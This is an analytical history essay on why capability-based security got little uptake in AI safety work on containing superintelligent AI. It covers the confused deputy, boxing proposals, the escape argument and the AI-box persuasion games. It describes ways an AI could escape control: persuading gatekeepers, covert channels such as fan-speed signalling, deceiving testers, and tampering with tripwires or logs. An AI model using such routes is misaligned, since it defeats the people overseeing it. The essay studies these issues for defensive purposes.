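# Why capability security stayed marginal in AI safety research before language-model agents

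## Capability security and the early AI risk community

Capability security is an approach to computer security that limits the harm a program can do by giving it only the access rights its task needs. It dates from the 1960s, when operating system designers first had to let many people's programs share one machine. Organised worry about superintelligent AI took shape from the 1990s on mailing lists and in small nonprofit institutes, and several people in those circles also worked on capability security or knew its leading researchers. Yet until about 2022, AI risk researchers put most of their effort into giving an AI good values and little into restricting what it could access. Language-model agents, which are language models connected to tools such as files, mail or a browser that take actions in several steps, became widespread only later.

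### Access lists and capabilities

An operating system has to decide which programs may use which files. It usually attaches an access list to each file, recording who may read or change it. When a program requests a file by name, the system checks whether the user running the program is on the list. Knowing a file's name doesn't give a program the right to use it.

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the term in 1966, as Henry Levy recounts in *Early Capability Architectures*, though a few earlier machines had similar addressing hardware. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined a capability as an unforgeable ticket. In the object-capability model, the form that most capability systems have taken, a program can affect only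 the objects to which it holds references. It can pass a reference only to a program it can already reach, so the ticket comparison is slightly misleading, since a person can give a ticket to anyone.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access lists and capabilities differ in how access is transferred. Textbooks often present the two methods as equivalent because both can be read from one table, with users or programs down the side, files across the top and permitted actions in the cells. An access list is a column of the table, and a program's set of capabilities is a row. The table omits the difference because it shows only who has access at one moment. Access lists also need a stable roster of names, so in practice they assign rights to user accounts. A capability system can assign different rights to each running copy of a program, even when the same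 person started them all.

### The confused deputy

The standard illustration of the difference is an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy described it about eleven years later in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), calling his account "nearly true".

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics on the use of language features in a file named (SYSX)STAT, a name fixed in its code. It could also write debugging output to any file the user named. Tymshare's staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write to files in its own directory, so that it could update the statistics.

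The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user who learned that name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The user had no right to change the billing file but needed no permission to type its name. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

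| What the compiler writes | Who chooses the file | Right used at Tymshare | Right used with capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics, to (SYSX)STAT | The compiler's programmers | The compiler's licence for SYSX | A capability to STAT alone, supplied in advance |
| Debugging output, to the user's own file | The user | The user's right to that file | A capability the user passes in |
| Debugging output, to (SYSX)BILL | The user | The compiler's licence for SYSX | None: the user has no such capability to pass |

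The fault is in the third row, where one party chose the file but it was opened under another party's right. Hardy called the compiler a deputy because it acted with authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it. It was confused because it could not specify which authority to use for a given write.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds each inadequate. The compiler could refuse any debugging file in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two, and other things besides files needed protection. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions under which a program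 could open a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

In a capability system, the compiler holds one reference to the statistics file and no general right over SYSX. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a reference to a file the user can already write to. The compiler writes debugging output through that reference and statistics through its own. A user who wants to destroy the billing records has no reference to them to pass, and the name "(SYSX)BILL" doesn't grant access, so the compiler doesn't need a list of forbidden names.

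This design does not protect every badly written program. Miller and colleagues concede that no security model can, and they point out that a deputy can still go wrong if it holds several capabilities and tries each until one works. The design does rule out the trick played at Tymshare, in which someone names a resource and uses another party's right to access it.

### Ambient authority and least authority

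Ambient authority is access a program has because of who runs it, whether or not its task needs that access. Miller and colleagues define the term as authority a program exercises without selecting it, which also covers the compiler's licence. On Unix, a program asks to open a file by name without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails. Miller and colleagues compare this to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by magic for the people allowed through.

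Most everyday software runs with all of its user's rights. Langley (2005), in *A Practical UNIX Capability System*, observes that nobody hands a shop cashier a wallet and asks him to take out the right amount. Yet the text editor Langley used to write his report could have opened his secret encryption keys and emailed them to a stranger.

The opposing rule is least authority, which gives a program only the access its task requires. Many writers call it least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder's term. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro use two Unix commands that copy one file to another to show that the access a program needs depends on how it receives its instructions. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives cp two file names as text. cp has to open the files itself, and the user could have named any file, so even its least authority covers all the user's files. In "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt",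 the user's command shell opens both files and passes the open connections to cat. cat then needs access only to those two files, but Unix still gives it the user's full rights.

### Permission, authority and confinement

How much harm a program can do depends on more than what it can access directly. Miller and Shapiro call a direct access right a permission, and use authority for everything a program can bring about, directly or through others. For example, Alice has permission to read a password file and to send Bob messages, but Bob has no permission to read the file. If Alice copies the text to him, Bob has authority to read the file even though he lacks permission. An analyst therefore has to know how Alice behaves, as well as who holds which rights, to work out Bob's authority.

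The same gap can be used for protection. If Alice wants to lend Bob access to a third program, Carol, she can give him a reference to a small program that forwards his messages to her. To end his access, Alice tells the forwarding program to stop. Bob still holds his reference, but it no longer leads to Carol. Miller and Shapiro argue that critics who claimed nobody could withdraw access in a capability system were looking only at permissions.

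Confinement is the harder problem of preventing a program from passing information or access to anyone not approved to receive it. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Even if the program can access only the data it was given, it may leak them to its owner. It might write to a file the owner can read, or encode a few bits in the bill. It might also vary its use of the processor and disk, so that another program could read the message from changes in the machine's speed. This last method uses a covert channel, a path that the system's designers did not intend to carry information. Lampson thought a supervisor program could in principle block such paths, for instance by slowing the confined program down or generating spurious disk activity. He warned that this might take substantial resources, and suggested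 limiting the rate of leakage as a less demanding alternative.

Capability systems solve part of this problem. The supplier provides only code, and the customer starts a fresh copy and supplies every reference it begins with. Miller and Shapiro compare the running program to a pocket calculator with no wires coming out of it. The buyer may doubt its arithmetic but can see that it has no connection to the manufacturer. Their argument covers only the overt routes the system provides for communication, and they explicitly set aside covert channels. That omission may be acceptable for an ordinary untrusted program, but this depends on the threat model, which states who the attacker is, what the attacker can do and what must be protected.

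### The AI risk community

The AI risk community had a very different attacker in mind. Its best-documented early meeting place was the Extropians mailing list of the 1990s, run by the Extropy Institute, an organisation of technological optimists who hoped to extend human life and abilities. Two graduate students had started the institute with no money, one of them recalled in the Roots of Progress newsletter. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, citing Wikipedia, names among the members the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the most prolific early writer on AI risk. In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and others spent two weeks on the list debating the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge's idea of a "singularity", in which greater-than-human intelligence would bring changes people could not foresee (Finney, Hanson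 and colleagues, 1998). Vinge and Yudkowsky both took part.

A year later, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the list how the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, had found their first funders and volunteers. He added that readers could guess why he wanted to know. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Much of the discussion moved to SL4, a mailing list he set up for people already comfortable with the most extreme technological forecasts. LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning that also became the main public forum for AI risk, followed in 2009.

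These groups shared a small vocabulary. Superintelligence meant intelligence far above human level in practically every field. In a hard takeoff, AI would go from roughly human level to superintelligence too fast for people to respond. This might end in a singleton, a single agent or institution with decisive control over the world. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose own goals are reliably good for humanity.

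Containment, or "boxing" in the early literature, meant keeping an AI from affecting the world except through approved routes. Writers usually pictured an AI on an isolated computer, exchanging text with a human gatekeeper who could release it. Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority applies easily here if extended from programs to people. An AI with permission only to send text may have authority over anything it can persuade its reader to do.

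### People in both circles

The two fields overlapped, though unevenly. Mark Miller, the central figure on the capability side, coordinated the capability-based programming language E. The profile *Mark Sam Miller* also lists three 1988 papers he wrote with Eric Drexler on computing systems organised as markets. Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist who wrote *Engines of Creation*, was on the Extropians list. Christine Peterson co-founded the Foresight Institute with him and later wrote a paper with Miller and Allison Duettmann on risks from nanotechnology and advanced AI. According to the Foresight Institute, the paper treats computer security as a prerequisite for its proposals. Marc Stiegler, a programmer and science fiction writer, worked on the Powerbox, a pattern for giving a program access to a file when the user picks it.

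Two other list members came from cryptography. Nick Szabo developed the idea of smart contracts, agreements that software carries out, and spoke on it at the Extropy Institute's 2001 conference, according to CryptoCoinsNews. Wei Dai proposed the digital currency b-money in 1998, later wrote extensively on LessWrong, and hosts an index of the old Extropians archive. Neither was chiefly a capability researcher. Perhaps the most telling link, though a minor one, is that Miller and colleagues thank Hal Finney, along with Hardy and Stiegler, for detailed comments on their 2003 paper. Finney had taken part in the 1998 singularity debate.

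Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation, at least for the community as a whole. Capability researchers had spent decades studying how to use programs one does not trust, and some of them could easily have contacted the people most worried about untrustworthy AI. It remains to be explained why so little of their work entered AI safety research. How little has to be checked in the written record, since writers on containment could have used the same ideas under other names.

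Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true. AI risk writers may have believed that a superintelligence would escape any restriction, making careful access control pointless. They may have judged that an AI's values would decide the outcome whatever safeguards surrounded it. They may have liked the approach but doubted that anyone could build secure software or persuade the world to adopt it. The two groups may have been less close than their shared members suggest, if each was working on a different problem. Or there may have been nothing to secure, because no deployed AI yet held the files, mail and passwords that access control protects. If this last explanation is right, interest should have grown once AI agents appeared, even among people who still expected a superintelligence to escape.

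## What AI risk writing said about containment before 2023

If AI risk writers had agreed that containment was hopeless, that would largely explain why their work left out capability security. The best evidence for such an agreement comes from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who wrote or co-wrote a large share of the papers on containment. His review *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012) reports a "general consensus" among researchers that confining a superintelligence is "impossible to successfully maintain".

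Yampolskiy offers little support for that sentence. He cites no survey, only Vinge, the philosopher David Chalmers, and the role-playing experiments in which Yudkowsky, playing a boxed AI, talked some gatekeepers into releasing him. Chalmers is weak support, because he also proposed keeping the first AI systems in simulated worlds until people understood how they behaved. He thought this safer than giving them bodies, though not foolproof. Confinement had other supporters too, some of them well known. The review traces the idea to visionaries such as Drexler, Mark Miller's co-author, who suggested confining very advanced machines so that people could study and use their output safely. It also describes sealed hardware as a common theme in online singularity forums.

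Yampolskiy's later paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the consensus claim, quoting earlier work in almost the same words, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

### Early boxes, 2010 to 2014

Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI alignment researcher, made one of the more technical containment proposals in a 2010 LessWrong post on cryptographic boxes. It relied on homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting them. The untrusted AI would run entirely in encrypted form on a computer that held no decryption key, so even if it took over the computer, it would see and produce only encrypted data. The box would release a result only if an automatic check found the result friendly. Christiano admitted that it was optimistic to assume such a check would be available. Unusually, he treated a superintelligence as something a box might hold,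 but he wanted to use the box to get a Friendly AI from an unfriendly one.

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, concentrates on the conversation between the AI and its users. The subtitle applies Lampson's term "confinement problem" to AI. The proposed protocol restricts people to "safe questions", whose possible answers are so limited that the AI can't compose a message of its own. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, describe a strict version that allows only a small number of yes/no questions and securely shuffles the answers before anyone sees them. Ten yes/no answers allow only 1,024 different messages, which leaves no room for a persuasive argument or a working program. Yampolskiy's protocol also puts unintelligent programs between the AI and its supervisors, and gives those programs no option to release it.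 The AI couldn't persuade these programs, though a clever one might still find a bug in them.

Lampson's covert channels are also a problem for AI containment, because access rights can block a direct way of sending a signal and leave an indirect one open. IAI's *The AI containment problem*, an online article that shares much of the paper's wording, gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. An engineer could take away control of the fan, but an automatic fan would still speed up when the processor worked harder and got hotter, so the AI could send the same signal by choosing when to calculate.

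Yampolskiy says only that the protocol "might delay" harm while people benefit from the superintelligence. The IAI text calls long-term confinement unlikely and offers the protocol in the hope of giving researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. These are low estimates of containment, but proposing a protocol to gain time implies a belief that containment could work at least temporarily.

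Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of the University of Oxford, studied a related design in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They considered an oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Anyone who read the answers could still be manipulated, and people could come to depend on the oracle without noticing. The three authors nevertheless judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, and they described a range of precautions that its owners could add. Yampolskiy notes that some people also hoped an oracle might help humanity build a safe superintelligence that needed no restrictions.

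The field's main survey came two years later. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, sorted the proposals into three groups: measures for society to take, external constraints on an AI's behaviour, and designs that make an AI safe from within. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of tasks.) They then named the proposals they found most promising:

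- For the medium term: regulation, merging with machines, confinement, oracles, and "motivational weaknesses", meaning limits built into what an AI wants.
- For the long term: value learning, in which an AI learns what people value, and human-like architectures.

This is hard to reconcile with a consensus that confinement was impossible, especially since Yampolskiy contributed to both texts. He most likely thought that permanent confinement was impossible but temporary confinement was worthwhile. Sotala and Yampolskiy also require a solution to make most AGIs safe, perhaps nearly all, or prevent them from doing considerable harm. This requirement counts against any box, because a laboratory that confines its own AI does not protect against a careless laboratory elsewhere. The same objection applies to giving one AI good values, though, unless that AI becomes powerful enough to stop the others.

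Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the subject its best-known vocabulary. It divides ways of controlling an AI into "motivation selection", which shapes what the AI wants, and "capability control", which limits what it can do. Bostrom uses "capability" in its everyday sense of an ability, so capability control is unrelated to capability security and covers anything that makes an AI less able to cause harm. It includes boxing (physical isolation and restricted communication), incentives, deliberate limits on an AI's intellect or information, and tripwires, which monitor an AI and shut it down if it appears to be behaving dangerously. Bostrom considered all of these temporary and auxiliary at best, since anyone who didn't plan to confine a superintelligence forever would eventually have to get its motives right.

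### Containment as a software problem, 2016 and 2017

James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy came closest to capability security in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) and a more detailed set of guidelines a year later. They started from the premise that careful developers would want to test a new AGI before using it. But an AGI that pursued its own survival might deceive its testers, tamper with the monitoring, leave copies of itself in other devices or break into computers on the internet. They used "containment" to mean the barriers that would prevent this.

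The 2016 paper names least privilege, the rule Saltzer and Schroeder had formulated four decades earlier. Both papers also list existing software for restricting programs, including seccomp, a Linux feature that limits the requests a program can make to the operating system, and Capsicum, which is part of the FreeBSD operating system.

Capsicum is a capability system. A program that enters its restricted mode can no longer open files by name. It keeps the connections it already holds, each with a defined set of rights, and can receive others only from a program that holds them. This is close to Miller and Shapiro's example of the "cat" command, except that the program loses the rest of the user's rights. Babcock and colleagues describe Capsicum more generally, grouping it with seccomp and the Chrome browser's sandbox as tools a program uses to have the operating system disable most functions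 before any risky code runs. Their description is accurate, but it omits how Capsicum grants particular rights and the research tradition behind it.

Their ranking of containment methods by cost suggests why the tool got so little attention:

- *Light containment* is cheap and convenient, and includes firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes. It probably wouldn't hold a superintelligence, but could keep a weaker AGI from escaping before its makers noticed they had built one.
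- *Medium containment* adds moderate costs that responsible researchers would probably accept, such as specialised hardware, outside supervision in real time, or preventing the AI from learning about its researchers between runs.
- *Heavy containment* has to withstand a superintelligence. Examples are the shuffled yes/no answers, homomorphic encryption, and a data centre in a very inaccessible place.

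Capsicum is a software sandbox, which makes it one of the light measures. Babcock and colleagues say most earlier work had concentrated on heavy ones. Writers assumed the contained AI would be superintelligent and able to use any theoretically possible exploit, and they accepted only barriers they had strong theoretical reason to think it could not get around. By that standard, ordinary access control hardly seemed worth studying. Babcock and colleagues thought the emphasis on heavy measures was sensible but incomplete, and described their guidelines as the first to deal meaningfully with the other two levels.

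They did not think existing tools were strong. They searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they checked had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. They saw no reason to think that any of these products would ever hold something smarter than a person. Graphics processors, which much AI research needs, made containment harder because their drivers are complicated and require low-level access to the hardware. They proposed combining several dissimilar barriers, so that one flaw would not open the whole system, and adding alarms so that a failed escape attempt would leave the AI worse off.

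| Year | Work | What containment meant | How the authors rated it | Security ideas involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Christiano | An AI running in encrypted form | Possible in principle, at great expense | Homomorphic encryption |
| 2011 | Yampolskiy | A restricted channel for questions and answers | A possible delay | Confinement, covert channels |
| 2012 | Yampolskiy | A superintelligence in sealed hardware | "Impossible" to maintain, by reported consensus | Physical isolation |
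| 2012 | Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom | An AI that only answers questions | Perhaps safer than an unrestricted AI, still dangerous | Isolation, limited output |
| 2014 | Sotala and Yampolskiy | An external constraint on behaviour | Promising in the medium term | Confinement |
| 2014 | Bostrom | Physical isolation and restricted communication | Temporary and auxiliary | Isolation, tripwires |
| 2016 | *The AGI Containment Problem* | Barriers that make testing safe | Useful for testing | Least privilege, seccomp, Capsicum |
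| 2017 | Babcock and colleagues | The same barriers, in several layers | A tool for testing, "not a long-term solution" | Capsicum and other sandboxes, virtual machines, intrusion detection |
| 2020 | *On Controllability of AI* | An isolated environment | Unlikely to succeed | Boxing, computability theory |

### Useless, temporary, or useful beside good values

Three opinions in these texts are easy to run together, and they have different consequences for capability security.

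Someone who believes containment is useless has no reason to study better access control for AI. *On Controllability of AI* comes closest to this position and calls powerful AI systems "uncontainable". It also cites a mathematical argument by Alfonseca and colleagues, which assumes a procedure that can tell, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. For any program that may or may not stop, one can build a second program that runs the first and then does something harmful. The second program causes harm exactly when the first one stops, so the assumed procedure could determine whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this. The assumed procedure therefore cannot exist, and a container that depends on it is impossible.

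The proof is sound, but it covers much less than the word "uncontainable" suggests. Yampolskiy points out that it holds only for arbitrary programs. Developers can refuse to run a program they can't analyse. More importantly, access control doesn't depend on predicting harm. If the Tymshare compiler were redesigned with capabilities, it could not overwrite the billing file, whether or not anyone could foresee what it would write. Access control needs a correct mechanism and a sensible choice of what access to grant. The theorem rules out neither, although it means no general test can check whether every choice was harmless.

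The more common view was that containment would work for a time. *Leakproofing the singularity*, the 2014 survey and Bostrom's book all take this view, though they differ on how long it might last. People who held it had a reason to improve containment, because a stronger box would leave more time to work on values, but they gave that work higher priority because they expected that any box would eventually fail or that its owners would open it.

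Babcock and colleagues saw containment as a complement to giving an AGI good values. They agreed that it was not a long-term solution, and said that an AGI would not need containing if it had learned human values and would help its creators correct its faults. But experience with software suggested that developers were very unlikely to get this right at the first attempt, so they would need somewhere safe to build and test imperfect versions. On this view, better containment makes value learning easier to develop, because researchers can find out what went wrong and try again.

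Containment could also conflict with value learning. An AGI has to know a good deal about people to learn what they value, and the same knowledge would help it manipulate them. A container that withheld all information about human psychology would obstruct value learning. Babcock and colleagues suggested looking for a set of information that would let an AGI learn preferences but not manipulate people. They did not know whether one existed, and expected value learning to weaken any defence based on hiding information.

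Most of these authors considered containment inadequate as a permanent defence against a superintelligence, but not hopeless. This opinion could well have turned researchers towards studying AI values, but it doesn't explain why those who did work on containment made so little use of research on capability security.

### One sealed box or many small grants

How these writers pictured containment may explain part of that. They usually imagined the whole AI on one side of a wall and humanity on the other, with a single opening between them. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a critical review of the AGI containment literature, defines a box by its control over what passes between an AGI and humans. Design then comes down to strengthening the wall, which Christiano worked on, and narrowing the opening, which Yampolskiy worked on.

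A capability-security researcher would begin by asking what each part of a system needs. Suppose a laboratory wants an AI to check the calculations for a bridge. In the usual picture, staff copy the drawings onto an isolated machine, the AI can do anything on that machine, and an engineer reads its report through a text channel. In a capability-based design, one component receives read-only references to the drawings. A second does the arithmetic and receives the numbers and a fixed amount of processor time, but no files. A third can add text to one report. None of them has a reference to the monitoring log, so none can alter it.

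Babcock and colleagues told people who asked why disconnecting the computer wasn't enough that disconnection does not protect the tests, the monitoring (including logs on the machine) or the hardware from the AI being tested. They improved on Bostrom's tripwires in the same way. An AI with full control of its hardware could remove a tripwire, but "internal security boundaries" could prevent it from doing so, and even from learning what the tripwires were. This is in substance the principle of least authority applied within the box. Yampolskiy's unintelligent go-betweens, which have no power to release the AI, are an earlier instance of the same idea.

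Neither passage was developed into a general method. For a large cluster of computers, the guidelines describe two parties on each machine, a trusted enforcer with high privileges and an untrusted AGI process. Every part of the AGI belongs to the untrusted party. The guidelines divide containment into seven problems, including the threat model, human factors and tripwires, but they do not list the problem of deciding which component should hold which right.

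In slides hosted on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Babcock took a finer-grained view of output, asking which outputs were safe to look at and who could safely see them. He considered showing a result to developers much less risky than publishing it. He also thought output was safer if the AI had optimised it for a known purpose other than persuasion, and that the classifiers of the day, programs that sort data into categories, posed no risk. "A container's job is to enforce policy," he wrote. A capability researcher could have agreed with all of this, although Babcock was concerned with controlling which messages reached which people, while a capability system controls references to resources.

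A sealed box with a text channel follows the principle of least authority if the AI's only task is to answer questions, because the AI can send text and do nothing else. Writers on boxing had thus applied the principle once, to the AI as a whole. They had little reason to apply it again while they imagined an AI with one task and one connection to the world.

Dividing the AI's access into smaller grants wouldn't have resolved their main worry either. In the bridge example, the engineer still reads the report, and a superintelligence might use it to persuade the engineer to do almost anything. Components that share a processor could also signal to each other through covert channels. Small grants are most useful against an AI that makes mistakes, or one that is clever but limited. *The AGI Containment Problem* does cover such systems, since it mentions security risks from "accidents and defects",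 but most of the earlier literature was about far more powerful ones.

### How far these texts speak for a community

Yampolskiy wrote or co-wrote six of the nine works in the table, Bostrom wrote or co-wrote two others, and Christiano wrote the remaining post. Nine texts by so few authors can show what a newcomer looking up containment would have found and which ideas were available to cite. They are weak evidence of what several hundred people on mailing lists and blogs believed, and weaker still of why those people chose other subjects. Authors who write about containment are also more likely than their colleagues to think it worth some effort, since people who thought it pointless may have written about something else.

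It is unclear whether anyone has written a systematic history of the question. The reviews by Yampolskiy, by Sotala and Yampolskiy, and in *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* describe and assess proposals, but they do not trace what AI risk writers borrowed from computer security and what they passed over.

The best evidence of how little containment work existed comes from people who were trying to do it. Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2017 that researchers had made encouraging progress on restricting what an AGI could say to its operators, but had done "essentially no work" on preventing it from tampering with data or hacking its way to the internet. They were presenting their own guidelines, so they had some motive to understate earlier work, but they knew the literature well, and one of them had written much of it. They expected cybersecurity tools to reduce the risk of escape substantially.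 At least a few donors thought containment worth funding. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Effective Altruism Ventures, both within the community, funded the group, and the Future of Life Institute and Elon Musk supported part of Yampolskiy's work.

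## The argument that a superintelligence would escape

The pessimism in the containment papers rests on an argument older than any of them. It has five premises, and Vinge, Yudkowsky and Chalmers each supplied some of them:

1. The AI is far cleverer than the people who keep it.
2. An AI that is of any use has to communicate with people.
3. People are open to persuasion.
4. No computer system is free of flaws.
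5. One escape is final, because nobody could recapture a superintelligence or undo what it did.

The conclusion is that no container will hold a superintelligence for as long as its keepers need. The first three premises imply that the AI could escape by influencing its keepers, and the first and fourth imply that it could escape through the software. The fifth explains why even a good container isn't enough. Suppose the AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping each day, independent of other days. It then has about a 31 per cent chance of escaping within a year and a 97 per cent chance within ten.

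On these premises, finer access control might reduce the daily risk from software flaws but would not eliminate it, and the AI could still persuade someone to let it out.

### Where the argument came from

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) answered Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman machines, either physically or by building rules into them. Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house and having only limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. After some years, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set him free.

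At that ratio, a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for the masters. He could spend a century drafting one message and they would wait less than an hour for it. But they would still read at their own pace, so thinking faster would improve his advice without letting him send many more messages. Vinge called this advantage in speed "weak superhumanity", and his argument against physical confinement requires nothing stronger. He expected a strongly superhuman mind to differ from ours more profoundly, and doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of thinking.

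Vernor Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make an AI less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that human competition would favour the rivals. The same objection applies to any container that makes an AI less useful, whether or not the AI could escape from it.

Vinge's prisoner gives his masters advice that frees him as a side effect, without ever asking for his freedom. In the version that Yudkowsky made famous, the keeper knowingly opens the box. Yudkowsky introduces it with an imagined dialogue in which one person proposes sealed hardware with a single channel to the programmers. The other replies that it doesn't matter how secure the box is, because "Humans are not secure," and adds that an AI that thinks faster and better than a person could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal.

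According to a blog report of a talk by Chalmers, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he thought simulated evolution was the most plausible route to superintelligence and, if run in a virtual world, also the safest. One of his conditions was "no red pills", an allusion to the film *The Matrix*, in which a red pill takes people out of a simulated world.

When Chalmers published the argument in 2010, he called the leakproof singularity an unattainable ideal, because anyone who watches a simulated world receives information from it, and a world that nobody could watch would be pointless. He also argued that a superintelligence that could read human texts could work out how to make its observers release it, even if it never spoke to them directly. Its keepers would therefore have to hide human psychology from it and, as far as possible, the fact that anyone had designed its world. Chalmers cited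 Yudkowsky's experiments as evidence that an AI could talk people into releasing it.

### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky (2002) announced the first two *AI-Box Experiments* to the Extropians list on 6 July 2002. In each, Yudkowsky played the AI, and a volunteer who believed that no AI could persuade him to release it played the gatekeeper. They had to talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hadn't released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky paid him a small sum.

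| Game | Gatekeeper | Stakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Nathan Russell | Yudkowsky pays $10 if he fails | Released |
| July 2002 | David McFadzean | Yudkowsky pays $20 if he fails | Released |
| Third | Not named | Gatekeepers offer to pay if persuaded, in the thousands of dollars | Released |
| Fourth | Not named | As in the third game | Not released |
| Fifth | Not named | As in the third game | Not released |

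Yudkowsky told the list that the July game had taken about four hours in total, well over the minimum, since the AI may go on for as long as the gatekeeper will listen.

He and his first two opponents had agreed on nothing beforehand except secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol after the second game, and says he had followed the AI's part of it in both. Its main rules are:

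- The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time but may resist in any way, including flat refusal or stepping out of character.
- The AI player may promise anything within the story but may not offer or threaten anything real.
- The release has to be voluntary. The AI doesn't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words, or by getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint or a limited internet connection that a real AI could use to get out.
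- One gatekeeper has sole power over the release, and may not consult friends or make the AI face a committee.
- The AI player decides how every test within the story turns out. If the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the AI player says what the gatekeeper finds there.
- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Some of these rules make escape harder for the AI than real containment would. Vinge's prisoner would lose under the third rule, because advice that frees him by accident doesn't count. The rules on sole power and on tests help the AI, since a real laboratory could require several people to approve a release and could run its own checks.

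The only account of the three later games is Yudkowsky's essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* People had begun to offer him stakes such as $5,000 if he could persuade them. They seemed to him curious rather than convinced that an AI could never persuade them, but the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose it, then won the first game and lost the next two. He stopped there because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

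### What five unpublished games can show

When a list member asked Yudkowsky what the games would prove, he replied that people kept saying they couldn't imagine anything an AI might say that would move them against their will. He wanted to show that they were wrong. Even one honest release is good evidence that they were, because the gatekeepers had been sure of themselves and a human still changed their minds. A superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive.

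The five games are weak evidence of how often gatekeepers in general would give way. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three releases would fit a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. They were not a random sample, and the later three differed from the first two both in their opinions and in what they stood to lose. The higher stakes may have made the later three more resistant, but five games are too few to tell. If the stakes made no difference, there would still be a 30 per cent chance that both low-stakes games were among the three that ended in release.

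Finney (2002), replying on the list, called the experiments fascinating and agreed that a superintelligence should be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky. But he wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been, and what they imagined would happen if they gave in. He suggested having other people question each gatekeeper in public first, so that everyone could see how firm the gatekeeper's resolve was. Yudkowsky liked the idea and said he would suggest it next time.

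The secrecy makes Finney's doubt impossible to resolve. Yudkowsky defended it by arguing that people who read a transcript would say they wouldn't have fallen for that, while people who didn't know what had happened would find it harder to convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them. This is reasonable if the aim is to shake people's confidence, but it also prevents anyone else from finding out whether the winning argument would work on a trained guard or on someone guarding a real AI. The argument might have depended on the gatekeeper knowing that no AI was there. Yudkowsky has said only that he used no clever trick and "did it the hard way", and he himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

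In July 2002 Yudkowsky nevertheless drew a conclusion about security from the games. Another list member had remarked that an AI able to argue its way out would never have been contained in the first place. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but expected people to keep proposing larger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory. He wrote that all such proposals were "moot" if one could clearly demonstrate that humans cannot keep the AI in. He had already told the list that an AI could influence the minds around it even if it complied with every digital and physical precaution.

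These remarks show how the escape argument could have pushed capability security aside. If the person guarding the system will let it out, there is no need for stronger technical barriers. This inference is sound for the box in the protocol, where one person can release everything at once, but weaker for a system in which no single person or program has that power.

### Cleverness without a reference

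Least authority limits what intelligence can achieve, even if the first premise is true. Under least authority, a program that knows only the name of Tymshare's billing file cannot obtain a reference to it by reasoning, however intelligent it is.

A superintelligence that lacked a reference would have to obtain one by exploiting a flaw in the system or by persuading someone who held it. The danger in the first premise therefore depends almost entirely on the third and fourth. The exceptions are physical effects that the access rules don't cover, including covert channels, which are a problem for any attempt to limit communication.

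### Leaks measured by capacity

Access control can weaken but not remove the second premise, that a useful AI must communicate. Designers can decide who receives the AI's output and in what form, but somebody has to receive it.

Lampson's confinement problem is a version of this one. His customer already applies least authority by giving the untrusted program only the data it needs, but the program can still leak that data. Forbidding the program to call any other program would prevent this, but Lampson considered such total isolation quite impractical. He then allowed the program to call others if they were also confined or the customer trusted them not to leak. This shifted the difficulty to the trusted programs. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

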